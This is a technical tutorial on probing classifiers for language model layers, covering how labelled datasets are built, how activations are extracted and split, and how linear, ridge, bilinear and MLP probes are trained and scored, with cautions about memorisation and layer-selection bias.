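# Probing language model layers for syntactic, semantic and factual knowledge

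## What a probe is and what it can measure

A probe is a small supervised model trained to predict a property of a text, such as a word's part of speech, from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. The language model stays fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on examples it was not trained on, the numbers contain information that correlates with the property. It is less clear what else a good score shows, and researchers debate this in much of the probing literature.

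A language model learns by predicting words, and nobody programs grammar into it. Whatever it learns about nouns and verbs is spread over long lists of unlabeled numbers. A probe is one way to find out what information those lists contain.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token, called the token's activation (or hidden state) at that layer. For example, if each of the five words in "The old man the boats" is one token and the model has 12 layers, the model computes 60 activations on top of the five starting vectors, and a probe could take any of them as its input.

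A layer does not build its vectors from scratch. It adds to the ones it receives. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step as follows, leaving out a rescaling operation:

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + \text{Attn}_l(h_{l-1}), \qquad h_l = h'_l + \text{MLP}_l(h'_l)$$

Here $h_l$ stands for the vectors of all the tokens at layer $l$. Attention ($\text{Attn}$) moves information between tokens, so what it adds to the vector for "man" can depend on "old" or on "boats". The MLP, a small network inside the layer, then works on each token's vector separately. (An MLP probe is a different network, outside the model.) The activation at layer $l$ is therefore the starting vector plus everything that layers 1 to $l$ have added to it. The starting vector encodes the word's identity, which stays in the sum unless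 a later layer cancels it.

"The old man the boats" is grammatical, though it looks like a mistake on first reading. "The old" means old people, and "man" is a verb, as in manning a ship. A part-of-speech tagger has to label "man" as a verb here and as a noun in "The old man slept".

The starting vector cannot support that distinction, because the model looks up the same one for "man" in both sentences. Köhn (2015), in *What's in an Embedding?*, made this point with the word "put", whose tense depends on the sentence around it. A classifier given only a context-free vector labels a word the same way every time, so it does best by choosing each word's most frequent label. For "man" that is presumably noun, which is wrong in the sentence about the boats. A probe that labels "man" correctly in both sentences must be using information the layers added.

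In models such as BERT, attention runs in both directions, so "the boats" can contribute to the activation for "man". In GPT-type models, attention only reaches back to earlier tokens. Since both sentences begin with "The old man", the activation for "man" is then identical in the two, and no probe on that token could tell them apart at any layer. Evidence that "man" is a verb can appear only from the second "the" onward, so a probe may fail because it was applied to the wrong token.

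### The formal definition

The standard statement of the framework comes from Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. It starts from a model $f$ that maps an input $x$ to an output $\hat{y}$; for a language model, $x$ is a text and $\hat{y}$ a prediction of the next or a missing word. The model computes $f_l(x)$, its activation at layer $l$. The researcher picks a property $z$ and trains a classifier

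$$g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$$

on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P$ of texts with the right value of $z$ attached. In the running example, $f_l(x)$ is the vector for "man" at, say, layer 6, $z$ is its part of speech, and $\mathcal{D}_P$ is a collection of sentences with a tag on every word.

The simplest useful $g$ is a linear probe, $\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(W f_l(x) + b)$. With a set of 45 tags, the matrix $W$ has 45 rows, each containing the learned weights for one tag. A tag's score is the weighted sum of the activation's coordinates plus a bias from $b$, and softmax turns the 45 scores into probabilities. Training adjusts only $W$ and $b$.

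Belinkov writes the resulting score as $\text{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, where $\mathcal{D}_O$ is the data that $f$ learned from. The notation is clumsy but useful, because an accuracy of 90 percent depends on all four terms. A different classifier or a different set of labelled sentences can change the accuracy even when the model stays the same. "Layer 6 encodes part of speech" is shorthand that omits most of these dependencies.

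### Where the method came from

The earliest work used word vectors that assign one fixed vector to each word in the vocabulary, so there were no layers to choose between. Köhn trained linear classifiers on six kinds of these vectors in seven languages. From a single word's vector alone, the classifiers had to predict the word's part of speech, its case, gender, number or tense, and the part of speech of the word it depends on in the sentence. They predicted part of speech with 94.4 percent accuracy using vectors from the skip-gram algorithm, which learns by predicting a word's neighbours. Köhn's aim was practical, because researchers had been judging word vectors by plugging them into larger systems such as parsers, which showed whether the vectors helped but very little about why.

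In 2016 several groups moved on to probing what networks compute from a whole input. Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the hidden states of a translation system to find out how much source-language syntax it had learned without any being built in. *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks* (Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, 2016) tested vectors that represent entire sentences. In one test, every sentence contained the word "school", and the classifier had to decide whether the school was doing the action or undergoing it. Accuracy was 91 percent on vectors from Skip-Thought, a network that processes words in order, but about chance (48 and 49 percent) on two kinds of vector made by averaging word vectors. All three kinds gave 100 percent when the classifier only had to detect whether "school" occurred. These results are expected, because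 averaging discards word order. Ettinger and colleagues cautioned that a crude rule about word order might be enough to classify such simple sentences, so the 91 percent is weak evidence that Skip-Thought represents semantic roles.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) helped establish the word "probe" for a classifier attached to each layer of a network. Alain and Bengio studied networks that classified images, and used probes to predict the same set of classes from each stage of the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error rate fell from 94 percent after the first block of layers to 31 percent after the last, with almost no increases in between. This happened even though the network was not trained to make the classes easy to separate at its intermediate layers. Alain and Bengio noted that probes could also predict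 other labels, which is how language researchers have mostly used them.

*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) turned probing into a benchmark of ten tasks on sentence vectors, each with 100,000 training sentences. In some tasks, the classifier predicts a surface property, such as the sentence's length. In others, it predicts the depth of the syntax tree, the tense of the main verb, or whether the sentence's two clauses have been swapped. Because the classifier's only input is a vector, researchers can use the same tasks to compare networks with quite different designs.

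### How probing differs from testing outputs

The obvious alternative to probing is behavioural testing, which means giving a model inputs and grading its outputs. Barez and colleagues describe this as treating the model as a black box. It remains the direct way to learn what a model does, but it's a poor way to learn what information the model had to work with. Conneau and colleagues use probing because realistic tasks mix many skills, and a system can often succeed by a shortcut. In SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs widely used to test understanding, 86.4 percent of the pairs labelled as contradictions can be identified by the presence of a negation, according to an analysis that Ettinger and colleagues cite. A system could do well on those pairs without identifying who did what to whom.

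Probing tests for one property at one place in the model, but it does not measure the model's behaviour. A probe might detect that a translation system represents "man" as a verb in a middle layer, yet the system might still translate the sentence as if it were about an old man. Belinkov cites a mismatch of this kind in a 2017 study by Vanmassenhove, Du and Way of how translation systems handle the English simple past and present perfect, where the probe's performance did not match the system's own.

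### Thermometers and craftspeople

Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers that take readings in many places at once. The comparison fits in one respect, because the probe's training signal never reaches the model's weights, so the model runs exactly as it would without the probe.

Unlike a thermometer, which arrives calibrated, a probe learns its scale from labelled examples, and in doing so it may learn things that are not in the activation in any interesting sense. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed that probes are more like craftspeople, whose work depends on their skill as well as their materials. They argued that if an activation preserves the identity of its word, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can memorise which words are usually nouns and which are usually verbs, and tag most of a text correctly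 from that alone. The linguistic knowledge would then be in the probe. They checked for this with random labels, which a probe can only learn by memorising. Memorised tags fail on "The old man the boats", but such sentences are rare and barely affect average accuracy on ordinary text.

Alain and Bengio's view of probes as measuring instruments is closer to Hewitt and Liang's view of them as learners than their metaphors suggest. Alain and Bengio acknowledged from the start that probes have trainable parameters, and they warned that a probe with too many inputs could fit even random labels, which would make its results meaningless. They also used only linear probes, whose training is a convex problem and so can't get stuck in an inferior local solution. A linear probe is about as close to a pure measuring instrument as a trained classifier gets. But it can still memorise, so it is safer to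 keep in mind Hewitt and Liang's view that a probe's accuracy partly reflects what the probe itself has learned.

### Three claims a high score might support

Suppose a probe uses activations from layer 6 to tag words with 97 percent accuracy. Researchers have drawn at least three conclusions from such results: that the information is present in the activations, that it is easy to extract, and that the model uses it. Belinkov found that early papers switched between these conclusions and used words like "quality", "readability" and "usability" without defining them. For example, Conneau and colleagues took a successful tense classifier to mean that the network stores "readable tense information", which implies both that the information is present and that it is easy to extract.

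The claim that information is present seems the weakest of the three, and it is almost trivial for a layer as a whole. Alain and Bengio cite the data processing inequality from information theory: if $Z$ is computed from $Y$ alone, and $Y$ from $X$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Layers can therefore lose information about the input but never add any. Anything a reader could work out about "The old man the boats" is already present in the five starting vectors taken together. The claim is more informative for a single token, because attention has to move the relevant information into the vector for "man" before a probe can find it there.

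To support the claim that a property is present, a probe has to beat sensible baselines on held-out data. Baselines matter because even random transformations can lower a probe's error. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that error fell from 8 to 2 percent across the layers before any training. A low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the property may be absent or the probe may have been too simple or trained on too few examples.

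How easily a probe can extract information depends on how that information is arranged. Alain and Bengio illustrate this by comparing a photograph of a lion with a dump of the raw bytes. The bytes contain at least as much information, but a person could recognize the lion only from the photograph. In ResNet-50, the probes' error drops by two thirds with depth even though information about the image cannot grow, so the arrangement must improve. Researchers can test ease of extraction by limiting the probe, or by measuring how many training examples, how much complexity or how many bits it needs to succeed. The distinction between the amount of information and the ease of extracting it also explains a dispute about probe design that Belinkov records. Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 for the most complex probe available, since it gives the best estimate of how much information an activation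 holds, while others insist on linear probes. Both are right, because linear probes are meant to test how easily the information can be extracted.

Probing does not test whether the model uses the information that the probe finds. The researcher trains $g$ after $f$ is finished, and $f$ runs without $g$. An activation can carry what Barez and colleagues call "leftover" information from earlier processing, which no later layer uses. This applies to linear probes too, although some early researchers hoped that whatever a simple classifier can find is what the network relies on. Their idea is a reasonable guess about where to look, but testing it requires an intervention. One could overwrite the part of the activation for "man" that marks it as a verb with the corresponding part from "The old man slept", and see whether the model's predictions for the rest of the sentence change. If they shift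 towards what would follow a noun, the model was using the signal. If they do not, the model may still use the information, since another token or a later layer may hold a second copy.

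## Preparing labelled examples and extracting activations

Training a probe to test whether layer 6 distinguishes nouns from verbs, for example, requires a table of activation vectors with a label for each one. Some choices made in building this table change the probe's score more than switching to a different language model does.

### Where the labels come from

Labelled examples for questions about grammar usually come from a treebank, a collection of sentences in which linguists have marked each word's part of speech, its grammatical features and the word it depends on. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) took words in six languages from Universal Dependencies, a project that applies one annotation scheme to many languages. They labelled each word with its dictionary form and its inflection, for example "walk" and past tense for "walked".

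Treebank labels commit the researcher to a particular theory of grammar. *A Matter of Framing* (2020) reports that the choice of linguistic formalism substantially affected results when the task was to identify semantic roles, such as who did what to whom. A low score may therefore mean that the model divides language up differently from the annotators. Annotators also disagree with each other. In *'Layer su Layer'*, Gorzoni, Pannitto and Masini (2026) had five people label the meanings of the same 100 Italian phrases of the type "layer upon layer". Agreement between pairs of annotators, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 (1 is perfect). That is high for judgments about meaning, but some of a probe's "errors" on such data will be answers that another annotator would have accepted.

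Another drawback of natural text is that its properties are correlated. A verb's subject is usually close by, for instance, so a probe can do well by linking neighbouring words. Templates break such correlations. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, generated 80,000 sentences like "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves", varying the distance between subject and verb and the number of nouns in between. The labels are correct by construction, but the sentences are repetitive, and a probe may learn the template instead of the property. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) includes a robustness test for this, in which a language model paraphrased the templated prompts.

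Researchers can also make negative examples by damaging good ones. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and inserted random words, deleted words, or shuffled five consecutive words. They labelled the originals grammatical and the damaged copies ungrammatical. Some of these labels are wrong, since deleting "old" from "The old man slept" leaves a grammatical sentence. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 check 5,000 damaged sentences, and it rated 6.28 percent of them acceptable. A bigger worry is that people's mistakes rarely look like random damage, so a probe could learn to detect scrambled sentences but miss subtler errors.

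A knowledge base can supply the labels for factual statements. The truth dataset in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) starts from Wikidata entries that link a subject to an object by a relation, and uses one hand-written template for each of 37 relations. One true statement is "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army". Its false counterpart replaces the army with the Marine Corps, which is the correct answer for someone else in the database. This swap keeps the false statement plausible, but it can also produce a true statement by accident, because knowledge bases are incomplete and people can serve in more than one branch. The label also reflects what the database contains, which the model may never have learned. The dataset therefore samples subjects from every level of fame, so that well-known names don't dominate it.

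### Which vectors to save

To extract activations, the researcher runs the fixed model once on each sentence and saves the vectors its layers compute. The sentences must be complete because isolated words would give the layers no context to add.

Most studies save the residual stream, the running sum $h_l$ from the previous section. The main alternative is the attention output, $\text{Attn}_l(h_{l-1})$, which is only what attention adds at that layer. Li and Subramani compared the two and found that a word's dictionary form was much harder to predict from attention outputs, as expected, since the running sum still includes the word's starting vector. A researcher who wants only the layers' contribution can subtract that vector and probe $h_l - h_0$. This removes the direct copy of the word's identity, but other copies may remain if attention and the MLPs have added them.

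The software used to extract activations can make layers look more different than they are. Yen (2026), in *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict*, extracted activations from a 28-layer model and found that the library had applied a final rescaling step to the last layer's saved activations but not to the others. The vectors' average length fell from 393 at layer 27 to 273 at layer 28. The rescaling alone could cause a jump in a probe's score at the last layer. Yen also warns about inputs that begin with two start-of-text markers, which can happen when a prompt template and the tokenizer each add one.

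Each label belongs to a word, but the model may split that word into several tokens, each with its own activation. Ács, Kádár and Kornai (2021), in *Subword Pooling Makes a Difference*, tested nine ways of getting one vector per word. With mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, a small MLP probe at layer 6 predicted the case of Finnish nouns with 33.0 percent accuracy from the first token and 90.7 percent from the last. Finnish marks case at the end of the word. "Talossa" ("in the house") is "talo" plus the ending "-ssa", so if the tokenizer splits the word there, the first token is the same in every case. Attention could in principle carry information about the ending back to the first token, and the gap did shrink in higher layers, but at layer 6 the first token still had too little of that information.

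The choice of piece matters less in English, where mBERT's tokenizer split only 14.3 percent of words, than in Finnish, where it split 67.3 percent. The last piece isn't always best. For Arabic nouns, the first piece did slightly better (76.5 against 73.3 percent). The argument for the last piece is stronger in GPT-type models, because earlier pieces can't contain information about what follows them. Li and Subramani used the last piece but noted that it may not be the best choice for every model. Diego-Simón and colleagues averaged the pieces.

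The researcher must know which tokens belong to which word. Universal Dependencies divides "don't" into "do" and "n't", whereas a tokenizer may split it into "don" and "'t". One solution is to match words and tokens whose character positions overlap. Ács and colleagues ran the tokenizer on each treebank word separately, which guarantees a match. Diego-Simón and colleagues dropped sentences that they could not align or that contained web or email addresses, about 1,100 of 16,622 in total.

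**Whole sentences and passages.** A label such as "grammatical" or "true" applies to a whole sentence, so it isn't obvious which token to probe. Wang and colleagues probed the last token because, in GPT-type models, it is the only one that can draw on the whole text. The last token is usually a full stop, but punctuation can carry information about the rest of the sentence. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) reports that in GPT-2, accuracy stayed high at some layers when the activations of every token except the question mark were set to zero. The exact punctuation mark may not matter much. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), changing the final token of a prompt from a colon to a full stop had little effect on the direction that separated true statements from false ones.

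The last token is a weaker choice for longer texts. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 rules for combining the token vectors of a passage, across 17 concepts and three models. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long. Each rule was scored by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. The last token averaged 0.764 and the best rule 0.780. These averages include concepts that nearly every rule detected; on concepts of medium difficulty, the best rule led by 0.04 to 0.11.

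Coordinates of an activation can differ greatly in size. Li and Subramani found values of around 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while values in Llama-3-8B stayed below about 40. Probe training usually penalises large weights, which puts coordinates with small values at a disadvantage because they need large weights to have any influence. Wang and colleagues therefore standardised each coordinate by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. They computed both numbers on the training data only, so that the held-out examples could not influence the probe.

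### From a tagged sentence to a matrix

Take "The old man the boats" again, and suppose that this time the tokenizer splits "boats" into "boat" and "s". The sentence has five words and six tokens. A researcher who uses the last piece of each word would save these rows from, say, layer 6:

| Row | Word | Tokens | Activation saved | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | The | token 1 | determiner |
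| 2 | old | old | token 2 | adjective |
| 3 | man | man | token 3 | verb |
| 4 | the | the | token 4 | determiner |
| 5 | boats | boat + s | token 6 | noun |

If each activation has 768 coordinates, the result is a matrix $X$ with 5 rows and 768 columns, and a list $y$ of 5 labels. A thousand sentences of 20 words each give 20,000 rows. Each layer has its own matrix, but the labels are the same for all layers. Storing the word type and sentence number with each row is worthwhile because a careful split depends on them.

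### Training, development and test data

The researcher then splits the rows into three sets. They fit the probe's weights on the training set and use the development set (or validation set) to choose between versions of the probe, such as those with different layers, token positions or penalties on large weights. They should use the test set only after making those choices, to compute the final score. If they try 32 layers on the test set and report the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

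Wang and colleagues trained on 80 percent of their sentences, used the other 20 percent to choose the layer and the penalty, and tested on separate benchmarks of human judgments. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) used held-out data to choose the token position as well. The best position was the marker that ends the user's turn for Gemma-3-27B and the last token before the reply for Qwen-3.5-122B.

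Many treebanks come with a standard split into training, validation and test sets. When a dataset has no standard split, the simplest method is to assign its rows or sentences to the three sets at random. This ensures that the test examples are not in the training set, but their content may still overlap with it.

### How a random split can mislead

If "boats" occurs 30 times in the corpus, a random split will almost certainly put it in both the training and test sets. A probe can then get the test cases right by memorising that "boats" is a noun, a problem Hewitt and Liang warned about. *Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) describes an extreme case from earlier work by Bisazza and Tump, in which classifiers could predict even a random, meaningless feature with high accuracy as long as the same words appeared in both sets.

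The paper also measures how much memorising words affects part-of-speech accuracy. The model was a Czech-to-English translation system, and the labels came from a Czech treebank. The method splits the training sentences randomly into two halves and trains the probe on one. Test words that occur only in that half count as "seen", and those that occur only in the other half count as "unseen". Chance decides which half a word falls in, so the two groups are equally common and equally hard, and any difference in accuracy is due to memorisation.

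| Linear probe on | Training sentences | Seen words | Unseen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free word vectors | 50 | 98.5% | 74.3% |
| Context-free word vectors | 30,000 | 93.5% | 88.0% |
| Encoder output activations | 50 | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Encoder output activations | 30,000 | 95.8% | 95.9% |

With 50 training sentences, the probe on context-free vectors labels the words it was trained on almost perfectly but mislabels a quarter of the others. Context-free vectors score eight points higher than contextual ones on seen words but 13 points lower on unseen words, so testing only on seen words would rank the two the wrong way round. More training data narrows the gap between seen and unseen words, probably because a linear probe cannot store thousands of separate words and has to rely on features they share. MLP probes have more capacity, and on the encoder's activations they still did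 1.6 points better on seen words than on unseen ones after 30,000 sentences. These figures mostly concern rarer words, because common ones appear in both halves and drop out of the comparison.

Names can cause the same problem in factual data. Suppose a probe is trained to detect a model's wrong answers to questions about people, and the model gets most questions about one obscure painter wrong. If a random split puts some of those questions in the training set and the rest in the test set, the probe can score well on the rest just by recognising the painter's name.

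Leakage can also lower a score. Yen's data consisted of pairs of nearly identical examples, only one of which had a passage that contradicted the model's own knowledge. A random split often put one member of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set, so the probe tended to predict the label of the training example, which was wrong for the test example. Accuracy at layer 8 was 24.4 percent, far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. It rose to 56 percent when Yen kept both members of each pair on the same side of the split. A score well below chance is therefore a reason to check the split before looking for an explanation in the model.

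### Stricter splits and what they support

The remedy is to keep each group of rows on one side of the train/test split. How to group the rows depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

Separating **word types** between the training and test sets supports the claim that the probe has found a pattern that extends across the vocabulary. Separating dictionary forms, as *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (2026) does, is safer because it keeps "body" out of training when "bodies" is in the test set. When each example is a pair of words, this loses a lot of data, because every pair with one word on each side must be removed. In *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016), a study of pairs like "cat" and "animal", the dataset shrank from 70,679 pairs to 28,295. The development set also needed its own vocabulary, because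 tuning otherwise favoured memorisation.

*HyperLex* (2016), a dataset of similar word pairs, provides both kinds of split and gives an argument for the random one, which is that people who meet a new pair usually know at least one of the words already. This is a good argument if the aim is to build a useful classifier, but it is weaker in probing, where the classifier is only a means of learning about the activations.

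Running text can't be split so that the training and test sentences share no words, because nearly every sentence contains words like "the". Bisazza and Tump instead divided the vocabulary in two, training the probe only on rows for words in one part and testing it only on rows for words in the other. The test words can still occur in the training sentences and influence their neighbours' activations, but the probe isn't trained on the test words' own rows.

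Gorzoni and colleagues deliberately let a noun appear in both the training and test sets, but never with the same label in both. A probe that had memorised a noun's training label would then be wrong every time that noun came up in the test set, as happened by accident in Yen's case. A high score under these conditions is good evidence that the probe relies on something other than the noun.

Using different **templates** for training and testing supports the claim that the probe works in sentence frames it has not seen. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* keeps each of its 340 contexts on one side of the train-test split, together with all its variants (such as the same sentence about a man and a woman). In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) similarly kept together most prompts that shared a noun or a pair of names. This separation doesn't always change the result,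 but finding out requires running the stricter test. For probes that detect errors in worked solutions, *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports that keeping all versions of a problem together changed AUROC by at most 0.003 in five models.

Separating **entities** controls for names as separating word types controls for vocabulary, and any claim that a probe detects truth or error in general requires it. The broadest claims require testing on a new **domain** or with a new source of labels. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* includes such a test, training the probe on four types of error and testing whether it detects a fifth. Wang and colleagues make a larger change by training a probe on scrambled sentences and testing it against human judgments, so a good score is hard to attribute to the scrambling. A poor score is harder to interpret, because the property may be encoded differently in the new domain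 or the labels may mean something slightly different.

### Why scores from different studies are hard to compare

Recent studies have made quite different choices at almost every step:

| Study | Labels | Activation | Layer | Split or test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani | treebanks, six languages | last piece of the word | every layer | training, validation and test sets with similar label proportions |
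| Diego-Simón and colleagues | English treebank | average of the word's pieces | layer 16 | the treebank's own; templates as an extra test |
| Wang and colleagues | damaged sentences | last token, standardised | chosen on development data | outside benchmarks |
| Gorzoni and colleagues | hand-labelled phrases | the preposition, or an unknown-word marker in its place | every layer | no noun shared with the same label |
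| Yen | paired questions | end of the prompt in training, end of each claim in testing | every layer | pairs kept together; tested on a new task |

The same layer number can refer to different relative depths in different models. Layer 16 is halfway through each of the two 32-layer models that Diego-Simón and colleagues used, but two thirds of the way through the 24-layer BERT-large.

Agarwal argues that published improvements are often impossible to attribute because the dataset, the layer and the way of combining tokens all change at once. With everything else fixed, the combining rule made a difference of about 0.016 AUROC on average, while the method for computing a concept's direction from the examples made a difference of 0.15. For word-level probes in Finnish, Ács and colleagues found a gap of 58 percentage points depending only on which piece of a word was used. If two papers report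 90 percent and 80 percent for different models, the gap may therefore have nothing to do with the models. Comparisons between layers or models are much safer within a single study, where the labels, the extraction and the split stay the same.

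## Training a probe and scoring it on held-out data

Training a probe is easy once a researcher has a matrix of activations and a list of labels. Most mistakes happen afterwards, when the researcher chooses which layer's score to report and what to compare it with.

### Softmax regression

The linear probe $\text{softmax}(Wh + b)$ also goes by the name softmax regression, or logistic regression when there are only two labels. Universal Dependencies has 17 part-of-speech tags, and activations in Llama-3-8B have 4,096 coordinates. A probe for those tags has 17 × 4,096 = 69,632 weights in $W$ and 17 more numbers in $b$, which makes 69,649 parameters. Training looks for the values that minimise

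$$\mathcal{L}(W,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_i \; + \; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W \rVert^2$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the probe gives to the correct label of example $i$. The first term is the cross-entropy loss. If the probe gives "verb" a probability of 0.9 for "man" in "The old man the boats", that example adds about 0.1 to the sum. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. The second term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

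The penalty matters because, as Alain and Bengio warned, a probe with many inputs can fit even random labels. A linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can almost always split up to 4,097 training examples perfectly into two classes, whatever their labels.

Linear probes are still standard for current models. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) applied them to Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B. Three separate probes identified the subject, verb and object of sentences like "The actor will see the chef" with high accuracy, using the activation at the full stop.

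### Other kinds of probe

Ridge regression replaces cross-entropy with squared error. Each label becomes a row of zeros with a single 1 in the column of the correct tag, and the best weights then have an exact solution, which Li and Subramani used for their linear probes:

$$W = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top Y$$

Here $X$ holds one activation per row, $Y$ holds the label rows and $I$ is the identity matrix. The probe predicts the tag with the highest value. Training has no learning rate and no randomness. The $\lambda I$ term ensures that the inverse exists even when there are fewer examples than coordinates. Li and Subramani set $\lambda$ to 0.01. The same $\lambda$ constrains a probe less when the activations are larger, so its effect can differ between models. Ridge regression is also the natural choice when the target is a number. For example, Wang and colleagues used it to predict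 the log-probability that a model assigns to the text so far.

For two classes, the simplest probe of all is the difference of means. The researcher averages the activations of each class and subtracts one average from the other:

$$w = \mu_{1} - \mu_{0}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = w \cdot h$$

In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) take each statement and subtract the activation for a false completion from the activation for a true one. Averaging these vectors over all statements gives the difference of means, also known as the mass-mean direction. The only thing to tune is the threshold. However, this method ignores how much each coordinate varies within a class, so a coordinate that varies widely for unrelated reasons can dominate the score. Logistic regression can learn to give such a coordinate a small weight.

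Some properties belong to pairs of words. To predict which word "boats" depends on, a bilinear probe scores every candidate word $j$ against the word $i$ in question:

$$p(j \mid i) = \text{softmax}_j\left(h_j^\top A\, h_i\right)$$

The correct answer is "man". With 4,096 coordinates, $A$ has 16.8 million parameters, about 240 times as many as the part-of-speech probe. Hewitt and Liang also tested versions in which $A$ is the product of two thin matrices. An inner dimension of 50 would reduce the parameter count to 409,600.

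An MLP probe adds a hidden layer, $\text{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$, where $g$ sets negative values to zero. Li and Subramani used 64 hidden units, which would give 263,313 parameters, including biases, for the 17 tags. Hewitt and Liang used 1,000 units by default, which would give 4.1 million. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, the 1,000-unit probe scored 97.3 percent on part-of-speech tagging, against 97.2 percent for a linear probe. The gap was larger for finding the word that each word depends on, where the MLP probe scored 92.3 percent and the bilinear probe scored 89.0. Control tasks are meant to show whether those extra points come from the activations or from the probe.

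### What the development data decide

Researchers use the development set to choose the layer and token position, as well as settings such as $\lambda$ and the size of the hidden layer. They usually choose these settings by trying several values. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), which probes for upcoming events in stories, tries $\lambda$ values of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100, and breaks ties in favour of the stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues tried eight values, from 1/4 to 32. For probes that learn gradually, researchers can also use the development set to decide when to stop training. Hewitt and Liang halved the learning rate whenever a pass through the data did not produce a new lowest loss on the development set, and stopped after four such passes in a row.

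When labelled data are scarce, researchers use cross-validation instead of one fixed development set. They divide the data into, say, ten folds, train on nine, test on the tenth and rotate. If they also have settings to choose, they need a second, inner round of cross-validation within the nine training folds, which is called nested cross-validation. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports the effect of a small departure from this procedure. It used all the outer training data to determine how to rescale and rotate the activations, so the inner validation examples influenced those steps, though not the probes' weights. A strictly nested version changed $d'$, a measure of how far apart the probe's scores for the two classes lie, by only −0.03 on average, with individual changes between −0.20 and +0.12.

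### Choosing a layer

Researchers normally train one probe per layer, plus one on the starting vectors, so a 32-layer model has 33 probes. Plotting all 33 test scores is a fine way to describe the results, but the highest score is partly due to luck, as the previous section noted.

If every layer's probe had a true accuracy of 90 percent, each score measured on 1,000 test items would typically be about one percentage point above or below 90. If these deviations were independent across layers, the highest of 32 scores would average about 92 percent, even though no layer is better than any other. In practice, the highest score is usually inflated by less than this, because all the probes are scored on the same test items and those on neighbouring layers make similar mistakes.

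Choosing the best layer on the same data used to score it inflates the reported result, and several recent studies have measured by how much. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, probed 12 layers in each of 16 models for facts about a word's spelling, such as its last letter. Reporting the peak layer raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points across tasks, compared with choosing the layer on other folds. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found a larger effect in models of electrical brain recordings. Choosing the layer on validation data lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst of 36 cases. In nine cases, an intermediate layer had seemed to beat the model's output, but the order reversed when the layer was chosen on validation data. Choosing the layer on the scoring data can therefore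 lead to a wrong conclusion about where information sits, which is a more serious error than a slightly inflated score.

In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) call the best test score an "oracle" because nobody could find the layer that produced it without seeing the test results. They probed nine language models on 24 text classification tasks, trying eight positions within each layer. They proposed always probing the rescaled vector that enters the MLP at 60 percent of the model's depth, which beat the final layer's output by 2.4 points on average. However, they chose both the position and the 60 percent after seeing which locations did best on the same benchmark. The rule looks sensible, but testing its benefit fairly would require new models and tasks.

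Choosing the layer without the test set can take little compute. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers using difference-of-means probes and cross-validation on the training set. The winning layer's development score is still a little too high, for the same reason that a peak test score is. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), test scores fell below validation scores in 9 of 12 models.

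The selected layer may also change from one split to the next. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) repeated the selection on 50 random splits of 444 programming tasks, choosing layer 30 on 16 splits and layer 29 on 13. It would therefore be more accurate to say that correctness is easiest to decode in the late layers than that it "peaks at layer 30".

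Choosing a layer carefully on development data does not help if those data are too narrow. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the standard validation procedure selected layers 4 and 5 of Llama 3.3 70B for two of the probes, but probes at those layers were weak or close to chance on most of the other evaluations. When comparing models, fixing the depth in advance avoids the selection problem. *Represented but misread* probes each network two thirds of the way through.

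### What the score measures

Accuracy, the share of test items that the probe labels correctly, is misleading when one label is much more common than the others. If 2 percent of words are superlatives, a probe that never predicts "superlative" is 98 percent accurate. The F1 score for a label combines precision $P$ (how many of the words the probe calls superlatives really are) and recall $R$ (how many of the superlatives it finds):

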